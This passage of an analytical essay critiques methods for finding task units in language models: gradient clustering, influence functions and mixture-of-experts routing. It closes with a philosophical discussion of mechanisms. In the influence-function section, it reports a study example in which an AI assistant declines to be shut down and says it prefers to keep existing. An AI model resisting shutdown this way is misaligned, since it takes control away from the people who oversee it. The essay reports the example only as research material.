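Rosser concludes that the atoms capture types of task, not topics. Most of the labels do describe types of task, and no QDG run produced a similar list. But at least a dozen of the 50 labels mention the length or layout of the reply, such as "short phrase answers" or "numbered list generation". In this data, the usual form of a reply varies with the task. For example, a trivia question gets a word or a number, and a true/false question gets one of two words.

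The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that averaging revealed the tasks. Averaging should help most with long replies, but the atom for essays and paragraphs has a coherence of only 0.154, and the tasks with the highest scores, such as trivia, true/false questions and simple arithmetic, have very short answers. If the loss covers only the reply, as it often does in fine-tuning, the gradients for these tasks average over a handful of tokens. The end-of-reply token could be up to half the tokens in a one-word answer. A shared target token, which also shapes QDG's clusters, could contribute to the highest scores in the table.

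A comparison with random documents, especially ones with replies of similar length, would help separate these explanations. Rosser doesn't report such a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much coherence to expect from brevity alone.

### Steering a model with atoms

Each atom corresponds to a direction in parameter space, so Rosser could test it by changing the model. For five atoms, Rosser moved the added parameters in both directions along the atom, at five strengths. About 60 of the 100 test questions for each atom invited the behaviour being tested, and the rest were neutral. Rosser used a simple text-matching rule to check whether each reply showed the behaviour.

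| Atom | What the rule looked for | Unmodified | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | first line starts with yes, no, true or false | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | a marked block of code | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | typical requests for clarification | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | at least two lines with bullets | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | several lines that start with a number | 58% | 59% | 8% |

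The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is strong evidence that this atom affects how the model replies, because random damage would be unlikely to make a model write more lists. The falls are weaker evidence, because any large change to the parameters might stop a model from starting its replies with "yes", and Rosser reports that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. Changes of the same size in random directions would show how much of each fall is specific to the atom, but the paper doesn't include them.

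The detection rules cover only the form of a reply, as Rosser acknowledges. None of the five tests involved arithmetic, grammar or trivia, so the experiment doesn't show that an atom can make the model better or worse at a task. The atom with the largest effect, which controls a formatting habit, had one of the lowest coherence scores among the labelled atoms. This suggests coherence is a poor guide to how strongly an atom can steer the model.

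### Groups by source, writer or task

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) clustered documents in *GradientSpace* to divide training data into groups whose gradients don't conflict, then trained a separate set of LoRA parameters on each group. One of their datasets combined 3,000 examples each of finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. The method found seven clusters, which the researchers describe by their most distinctive words.

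Some clusters closely resemble the original sources. One contains the words "stock", "market" and "tax", and another contains "little", "girl", "Lily" and "Tom". The second must consist largely of TinyStories, which supplied the creative writing. The content of a cluster depends on what else is in the sample. When Michaud and colleagues clustered single tokens from TinyStories, they found separate groups for commas, quotation marks and nouns. Here the stories seem to fall mostly into one group, presumably because their gradients resemble each other far more than they resemble those of tax questions or Python code.

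Other clusters mix examples from different sources. One combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", and another combines "prime" and "matrix" with "loop". Sridharan and colleagues interpret these as groups with similar functional roles. They may be right, but the distinctive words would look much the same if the gradients had grouped the examples by vocabulary.

Their training results are better evidence that gradients add information beyond input embeddings. On the mixed data, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 59.1 per cent accuracy with the gradient clusters, 53.3 per cent with clusters based on input embeddings, and 38.3 per cent with random ones. However, the methods also differed in other ways, including the number of clusters. Clusters that help training also may not correspond to skills, since they could help by separating formats.

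In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) collected solutions to mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and clustered the gradients these solutions produced in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The clusters recovered which model had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7 per cent. Rosser cites this figure as confirmation that gradient clustering recovers functional groupings. But every solution belonged to the same broad task, mathematics, and the clusters separated the solutions by model. The two models may have used different methods, or they may have differed only in phrasing and layout.

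Wu and colleagues also clustered a mathematics dataset that had no known groups. They trained on the clusters, then divided the attempts at each problem among them. Compared with ordinary training, this improved the chance that at least one attempt was right by up to 10 per cent. Part of the improvement may not depend on what the clusters contain, because even a random division of the data sometimes helped in their earlier experiment on number puzzles.

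*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorted coding instructions into four clusters by gradient. The researchers read 400 examples, named the main type of task in each cluster, and found that 328 examples (82 per cent) matched their cluster's task type. They chose the names after seeing the clusters, and the categories, such as database queries and mathematical reasoning, also differ in vocabulary and notation. Still, the level of agreement suggests that document gradients can separate broad kinds of work.

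### Wording in small models, themes in large ones

Researchers had compared the gradients of whole passages before anyone clustered them in this way. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked which training passages most affected a model's reply. An influence function estimates how the probability of the reply would change if the training data contained an extra copy of a passage:

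influence = ⟨gradient of the reply, H⁻¹ × gradient of the passage⟩

H is the Hessian of the training loss, which they approximated. Without H⁻¹, this is the dot product of the two gradients.

They compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one example, an AI assistant declines to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with the reply. One was about a political coalition that "has no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages had few words in common with the reply but were related to it in theme. In one, a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert.

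Mathematics and code followed a similar pattern. For a word problem about clips, the smallest model's most influential passages often contained the word "clips" but no mathematics, while the largest model's included solutions to similar problems. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a reply, but their influence grew with model size.

The items were whole passages at every model size, so if averaging over many tokens were enough to reveal tasks, the 810-million-parameter model should have shown themes too. But it mostly showed shared wording, even though it is many times larger than the Pythia model that QDG used. For simple factual completions, however, the smallest model's top passages often contained the relevant fact.

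The choice of layers also mattered. When Grosse and colleagues used only the middle third of the largest model's layers, the top passages tended to be the most abstract. Top passages from the lower and upper thirds tended to share phrases with the reply, such as "Consumer Price Index". This suggests a low-compute variation on QDG that uses gradients from the middle layers alone.

The researchers usually didn't display passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and the researchers didn't know whether they reflected errors or real influence. This filter removes some of the surface-level matches, but it can't easily explain the contrast between small and large models, since it applied to both. The method also matters, because in the 810-million-parameter model, plain dot products between gradients produced top passages with no noticeable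 relation to the reply.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that a passage can get a high influence score because of a feature that accompanies the one of interest. They therefore trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and confirmed that the model had learned it from those sentences. The sentences that influence functions then identified were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact.

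They also cite two studies of larger models. In one, a standard search method based on shared words was better than an influence method at finding passages that supported a fact. In the other, which used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, supporting documents appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. So a larger model's gradients don't necessarily match passages by content.

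Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that small and large models respond similarly to changes in their training data. They trained models on ten data sources or selections and measured the loss on six test sets. Losses at 57 million parameters generally tracked those at 760 million closely, but the agreement was weaker on two question-answering sets, especially for the smallest models. This is compatible with the 2023 finding, because their largest model was smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared whole sources of data, and a source can help two models equally even if one learns phrases from it and the other learns themes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the kinds of text that contribute most to training vary with model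 size.

### The experiment that would isolate length

The token and document studies differ in so many ways that comparing their clusters reveals little about length.

| | Michaud and colleagues | Rosser |
|---|---|---|
| Item | one token | an instruction and its reply |
| Text | the Pile | instruction data from many tasks |
| Model | 19 million parameters, excluding embeddings | 4 billion parameters |
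| Parameters in the gradient | attention and MLP layers | those added by LoRA |
| Selection | confident predictions, some copying removed | no filter on the loss |
| Grouping | one cluster per item | several atoms per item |

The choice of text may matter most. People wrote or collected instruction data to teach particular tasks, so each document contains one task with clear boundaries. A page from the Pile may contain a calculation, a quotation and an advertisement, and its average gradient would mix all three. Many tasks in instruction data also have a characteristic form of reply. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, gradients followed the format more than the task, so document clusters could reflect reply formats even when their labels name tasks.

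To test the effect of passage length, a researcher could choose 10,000 random positions in the Pile and use Pythia-70M to compute the average gradient over the next 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens from each. The clustering method and number of clusters would stay the same. The sample couldn't use QDG's loss filter, because the model would confidently predict every token in very few long passages. If clusters of tasks appeared as the passages got longer, length would explain at least part of the difference. If the clusters only changed from grouping brackets to grouping legal documents and Python files, they would still capture surface-level patterns.

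A control could test whether shared vocabulary alone explains a cluster. For each passage, the researcher would replace every token's gradient with one for the same target token from an unrelated document, then average the replacements. The average would have the same mix of target tokens as the original passage but no common task. If it still fell in the same cluster as the original, the target tokens would be enough to explain the cluster.

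Nobody seems to have published this experiment, and the nearest equivalent uses activations rather than gradients. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model represents a prompt as closer to a paraphrase or to a different statement with similar wording. It compares the last token's activation with the average over all tokens in the same models, and finds a pattern consistent with earlier evidence that averages are more abstract. Activations don't depend on the target token the way gradients do, so averaging gradients could have a larger or smaller effect.

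### Do models learn named tasks in a stable order?

Clustering can only be expected to find human-named tasks if those tasks correspond to something in the model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that they do in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 91 tasks in advance, including copying, forming plurals, translating single words and doing arithmetic, and tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, throughout training. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 per cent.

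The order was similar across models. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, translation and harder multi-step problems. Over 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81 (1 means an identical order) and the lowest was 0.64. Some of the models were trained on very different text, so a single dataset can't explain the agreement.

The result depends on when a task counts as learned. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at half or 80 per cent of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach that share of a low maximum without being able to do the task. The fixed threshold can also mislead, because all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place. This raises the correlation between two models that fail at the same hard tasks, even if they learned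 the easier ones in different orders.

Some tasks combined simpler ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combination no earlier than either part. In 19 it learned the combination before only one part, and in 3 before both. All three involved finding a first letter. The basic version of that task used whole sentences, while many combinations used single words, so the basic task may have been harder than the combination.

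A stable order could arise simply because some tasks are harder or rarer than others, so it doesn't imply that each task has its own mechanism. Liu and colleagues also averaged each model's activations for each task over prompts it had answered correctly, which should cancel much of what was specific to each prompt. Tasks with similar averages improved on similar schedules. The researchers could predict the learning curves of held-out combined tasks from these similarities and the other tasks' curves, with an average R² between about 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model.

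This is evidence that activations contain information about tasks that people name, at least in models much larger than the one QDG used. But the researchers knew which prompts belonged to each task before they averaged the activations. An unsupervised method has to find those groups first, and in ordinary text the examples of one task are scattered among many other predictions.

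## From a cluster to a unit of the model

Suppose an algorithm does gather the examples of one skill, such as several hundred closing brackets after function arguments. A researcher who concludes that the model has a unit for closing such brackets relies on four premises:

1. The members of the cluster have similar signatures.
2. Tokens with similar signatures depend on the same parameters or internal representations.
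3. If tokens depend on the same parameters, one mechanism predicts them all.
4. That mechanism is a unit of the model, and neither a fragment of something larger nor a bundle of smaller parts.

Michaud and colleagues claimed less than this. They called gradient similarity a proxy for mechanistic similarity, and wrote that their clusters would give examples of skills for further study but not a mechanistic understanding of the quanta. That commits them to the first premise and, tentatively, to the second. But they also define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, and the caption to their opening figure says they "auto-discover" quanta. Read literally, the caption assumes all four premises. Rosser goes further, treating groups of documents with similar gradients as confirmation that gradients are organised around shared computational strategies.

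### Similar signatures and shared parameters

Many clusters fail the first premise, even though it sounds true by definition. For example, most of Rosser's atoms contained documents whose gradients had little in common. Clusters can also form through chains. The gradient (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but those two are at right angles. An algorithm that follows links between neighbours, as spectral clustering does, can put all three in one cluster. To support the premise, a researcher would compare the average similarity within a cluster with that among random tokens that have the same target, and check that the cluster reappears in a fresh sample.

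Even very similar gradients may not identify the parameters that the model used. Suppose two connections into the same neuron both carry an input of 3. One has a weight of 2 and contributes 6, while the other has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing. Their gradients are equal because a weight's own value doesn't enter into its gradient. A gradient shows which parameters could change a prediction, and these only partly overlap with the parameters that produced it. The indirect effects that Marks and colleagues tried come closer to identifying what the model used, since they estimate what would happen without a given feature.

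Agreement between methods would support the second premise if the methods err in different ways. Gradients, POLCA's curves and susceptibilities all depend on the loss on the target token, so a cluster of closing brackets could appear in all three simply because the target is the same. Activations tend to reflect the last token read, so it would be stronger evidence if they also grouped brackets that follow different words, though this could still happen because the model predicts a bracket in each context. The most convincing clusters would be those that several methods find and in which both the target and the preceding token vary.

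### One mechanism and one unit

The third premise can fail in an untrained network. Before training, a model gives every token roughly the same probability. The error signals then differ almost only in their targets, so the gradients should tend to group by target token, even though the network has no mechanism for closing brackets or anything else. Nobody seems to have run QDG on an untrained model. Doing so would require dropping the loss filter, since an untrained model predicts nothing confidently. The result would show how many single-target clusters appear without any learning.

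Selective ablation is the natural way to test whether a cluster corresponds to one mechanism in a trained model. A researcher could use half of a bracket cluster to locate the responsible part of the model, disable that part, and measure how much the loss rises on four sets of tokens: the other half of the cluster, closing brackets from other clusters, other tokens from the same documents, and a random sample. If the loss rose equally on all brackets, the mechanism would not distinguish the cluster from other closing brackets. If it rose on everything in the same documents, the part would probably process a type of text. Only a rise confined mostly to the held-out half would support the claim that one mechanism underlies that cluster. The researcher would also need to disable random parts of the same size for comparison, because Xu's random removals sometimes eliminated most of a model's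 accuracy.

If the mechanism closes function calls, it should also do so in a programming language that was missing from the sample, and disabling it there should have the same effect. Ablation on the original sample doesn't test this. Replacing an activation with a cluster's centre, as in the experiment on Qwen, or steering a model with a gradient atom shows only that a direction can change the output, and the model may not normally rely on that direction.

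The fourth premise is difficult because it requires deciding where one unit ends. Grammar correction appears three times among Rosser's 50 most coherent atoms, and code generation appears five times. Rosser suggests that the repeats may reflect levels of sentence complexity or families of programming languages, but they could also be arbitrary slices of one ability. The size of an atom depends heavily on the sparsity penalty. The typical atom drew on about 2,500 of the 5,000 documents with a penalty of 0.01 and about 100 with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 1.0, every atom was empty. Rosser reasonably chose 0.1 because it gave selective atoms, but that doesn't show that the model's own units are that size. Better evidence would be that a candidate unit stays whole when the model acquires it, when the model uses it in different tasks, and when the model loses it because someone disables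 it.

### Models that sort tokens themselves

Some models divide tokens into groups during training, so researchers can study the groups without clustering anything. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several parallel subnetworks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A small learned component, the router, scores the experts for each token and uses only the best few:

g(x) = softmax(W x)

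output = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the activation at that position, W is the router's weight matrix, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Mixtral, an open model, has 32 layers, each with eight experts, and uses two experts per layer for each token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Each token passes through about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters as a result.

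These groups involve no loss filter, no gradients and no similarity measure chosen by a researcher. In a model that predicts the next token, the router's input comes from the preceding text, so the target can't influence the router directly. If experts still specialised in punctuation and word forms, the clustering method could not be the only reason these patterns appear.

Early studies found that some experts specialised in surface features of the text. The model in *ST-MoE* (2022) had an encoder that read a text with gaps and a decoder that filled them in. Some encoder experts dealt mainly with punctuation, verbs, proper names or counting, but the decoder experts showed no meaningful specialisation in syntax or semantics. According to the paper, this was because many of the decoder's tokens were markers for the gaps, and because the router handled decoder tokens in smaller, less varied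 groups. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes similar results for other encoders, including experts with shallow specialities such as articles ("the" and "a").

Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no obvious pattern. At the three layers they examined, each expert received a very similar share of tokens from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only program-generated mathematics questions differed slightly. But indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also often shared an expert. In the middle layer of the three, 24 to 28 per cent of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance, so routing there depended partly on something that lasts longer than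 one token.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports the clearest case of routing by token. In a model with 32 experts per layer, the word ending "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it completed. One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". Mathematics and code seemed to be routed disproportionately to expert 21, but so were the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. An expert that appears to specialise in a subject can therefore be specialising in a few tokens common in that subject. These routing patterns formed early in training and hardly changed, even when the developers cut code from about 52 to 20 per cent of the training data and switched to a different training objective.

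The same test gave a similar result for DeepSeek-MoE but not for Mixtral. The OpenMoE paper suggests that Mixtral may have started from an ordinary trained model, which already represented meaning before it had a router. If so, a router trained from scratch learns to sort by token because its inputs mostly contain token identity early in training.

### Routing by meaning

More recent studies hold the token constant and vary its meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has two different senses. For each pair, they counted how many experts the two uses had in common and corrected for chance:

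score = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

DeepSeek-R1 chooses 8 of 256 experts, so two random choices would share 0.25 experts on average. After correcting for chance, an overlap of 3 experts gives a score of 0.35. In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was lower when a word was used in different senses than when it was used in the same sense. This gap was largest in DeepSeek-R1, and it widened in the middle layers of all three models.

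The word is the same, so its identity can't explain this. The words around it might, since two sentences about rivers probably share more vocabulary than one about rivers and one about finance. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1's larger number of experts could itself produce finer specialisation. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a more vivid example, in which "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" had only 14 per cent of its experts in common at the first two steps and 33 per cent at the third. The shared experts dealt with determiners and other function words. This example covers only one word in two phrases, and the surrounding words might explain the difference here too, because the phrases have no other word in common.

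In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than being subject specialists or simple token detectors. One of their main examples is an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. To label an expert, they collected the 20 passages where it added the largest vector to the model's running total, and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. Another language model then used the label to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated others. For most labels, its F1 score was above 0.8.

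Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels on new sentences. According to its label, for example, one expert should respond to "the" in "address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the labelled expert either contributed more to the target word than any other expert in its layer or ranked among the top eight. Ranking among the top eight is weak evidence, because this model, OLMoE, uses eight of its 64 experts per token, so any chosen expert that helps the target at all will rank that high. In 80 per cent of cases, the expert was inactive in sentences written for other experts, but an expert chosen at random would be inactive for 87.5 per cent of tokens. The evidence for the labels is the contrast with the matching sentences, where the model consistently used the right expert. The test did not involve disabling any experts, so it shows what an expert contributes but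 not whether the model would perform worse without it.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) also studied OLMoE and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each expert, it identified the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert, then sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 themes. An expert with a single speciality would have all 20 features in one theme, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 themes. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 themes in OLMoE and 11.3 in a larger model, gpt-oss-20b. One expert handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another handled medical conditions and electronic components.

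This is a counterexample to the third premise. Two predictions can use the same expert, and so the same few million parameters, without having anything else in common. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such pairings help a model because topics that rarely occur together can share parameters with little interference.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert had its greatest effect, which may represent only one of its roles. Their scoring was also more lenient. Half of their test passages were positive, so a label that matched every passage would have an F1 score of 0.67. Only 15 per cent of Lasy and colleagues' test passages were positive, so the same label would score 0.26. The table gives their average scores for different ways of describing the experts of gpt-oss-20b.

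| Basis of the description | F1 |
|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 |
| Summary of its most frequent tokens | 0.35 |
| Summary of its most frequent pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.42 |
| Summary of full passages where it was chosen | 0.42 |
| Summary of passages grouped by SAE feature | 0.49 |

A surface-level description using only pairs of tokens captured as much as a reader could get from full passages. Separating the passages by feature helped, which fits the view that each expert has several unrelated roles.

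Subject specialisation may be easier to see in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the neurons most specialised for each domain. Between different samples of the same domain, 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons were the same, compared with 15 to 24 per cent across domains. This is consistent with Mixtral's lack of subject experts, because neurons for biology could be spread over all eight experts. But domains also differ in vocabulary, so some of these neurons may respond to words that are common in the domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) casts doubt on specialisation in the experts themselves, and describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across domains.

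### What a router's choices can show

Routers also choose experts one token at a time, so they don't remove the bias that comes from studying single tokens. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Fan and colleagues. Experts often specialised in shallow syntactic features when the router chose separately for each token, but tended to capture subject matter when it made one choice for a whole sequence, based on its pooled tokens. Clusters of tokens and clusters of documents differ in a similar way, but here the difference appears without a clustering step. This suggests that the size of the item affects what kind of group forms, although sending a whole sequence to one expert gives experts little opportunity to specialise in individual tokens such as commas.

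The way models are trained also constrains the groups. Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If a training batch contained only legal text, a router that sent all of it to a legal expert would incur a large penalty, while one that spread the commas, nouns and verbs over different experts would not. Lasy and colleagues offer this as one reason why experts don't match subjects. The argument depends on batches being small, and OLMoE's contain 4 million tokens, which is probably enough to include many subjects. Some models also limit how many tokens an expert may process. In OpenMoE, an expert that specialises in line breaks can reach its limit early in a text, and later tokens then can't go to the expert that the router chose for them.

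The number of experts also affects what each one handles. A layer with eight experts, or even 128, can't give every topic and construction its own, so unrelated ones have to share. Specialisation may not be essential to performance either, since Olson and colleagues cite studies in which models with random routing did about as well as models with the usual kind. An expert is therefore a component that engineers built into the model, and the tokens it handles depend partly on load and capacity. Routing gives independent evidence that language models often separate tokens by form, but it doesn't show that an expert is a natural unit.

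The same caution applies to experiments that disable experts. Lasy and colleagues discuss studies in which removing a few experts turned a model's refusals on or off, or a model kept most of its coding ability with only half its experts. These results show that certain experts take part in a behaviour. To show that an expert is a unit for that behaviour, researchers would also have to measure everything else that changes when that expert is disabled.

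### Who picks the thing to be explained

Ablation could show that some part of a model matters for closing brackets, but not that this is the right behavior to explain, rather than a broader one such as writing code or a narrower one such as closing one kind of bracket. Philosophers who study explanation by mechanisms, mostly in biology and neuroscience, disagree about how far the system itself determines which behavior is the right one to explain.

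One position leaves the choice to the investigator. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and its parts are whatever contributes to that. The heart pumps blood and makes a sound, and the parts that matter depend on which of these we want to explain. Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that convention always plays some role in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins. On this view, a language model's clusters of brackets and line breaks are candidates for explanation, neither a success nor a failure, and someone interested in translation should collect examples of translation instead. Rai and colleagues take a similar view when they call a task a human-defined concept.

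Some choices of task work badly, and a researcher can't change that by stipulation. A researcher may define "predicting a line break" as one task, but a model that counts characters to do this in wrapped prose may not count them after a closing brace. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), describe how scientists redefine what they are explaining once they learn more about the parts. Redefining the task in this way is sensible, but it means that the system constrains the choice.

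Others hold that the units are in the system, waiting for someone to find them. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because an underlying mechanism keeps them together. The quantization hypothesis is similar in spirit. If it is correct, Michaud and colleagues write, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta, which people might then translate into something like code. On this view, clusters of brackets and line breaks may simply be the model's real units, and "translation" our name for an untidy collection of others. Herbst and colleagues lean the same way when they define domains by clustering the model's own output vectors, so as not to impose human categories. (Those domains are groups of tokens, however, so they could never include translation.)

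Craver's paper also contains the best objection to this position, because he wrote it about Boyd's proposal. Before we can say that one mechanism holds a cluster together, we must decide when two mechanisms count as the same. The clustering results give no stable answer to whether, for example, counting to 50 characters and counting to 80 are one mechanism or two. The number of clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in one model depended on how they varied its weights, and OLMoE's experts look like specialists or like mixtures, depending on which passages researchers examine. If the units exist independently of the methods used to find them, better methods should converge on the same boundaries, which may still happen but hasn't yet.

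A third possibility is that brackets and translation are both real and belong to different levels of one hierarchy. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver describes levels in which the parts of one mechanism are themselves mechanisms with smaller parts. A bracket mechanism could be a part of writing code, as a valve is a part of the heart. Clusters of single tokens would then reveal the lower level, and the absence of named tasks among them would be weak evidence about the levels above. Michaud and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that quanta may form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Rosser's several atoms for grammar and for code might similarly be parts of larger abilities.

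This view fits the evidence almost too easily, since any cluster can be assigned to some level. There is also little evidence that the levels nest neatly. One bracket mechanism might serve code, citations and arithmetic, which would make the arrangement a network with shared parts rather than a tree. The experts that combine herbs with C directives don't follow the hierarchy of topics at all, though neurons or directions within an expert still might.

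Craver's criterion would make the claim testable. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Disabling the supposed bracket mechanism in a model writing code should therefore produce programs with unclosed calls. Conversely, switching the model from Python to a language with fewer brackets should change the mechanism's activity, while an equally large change in the subject of an English essay should not.
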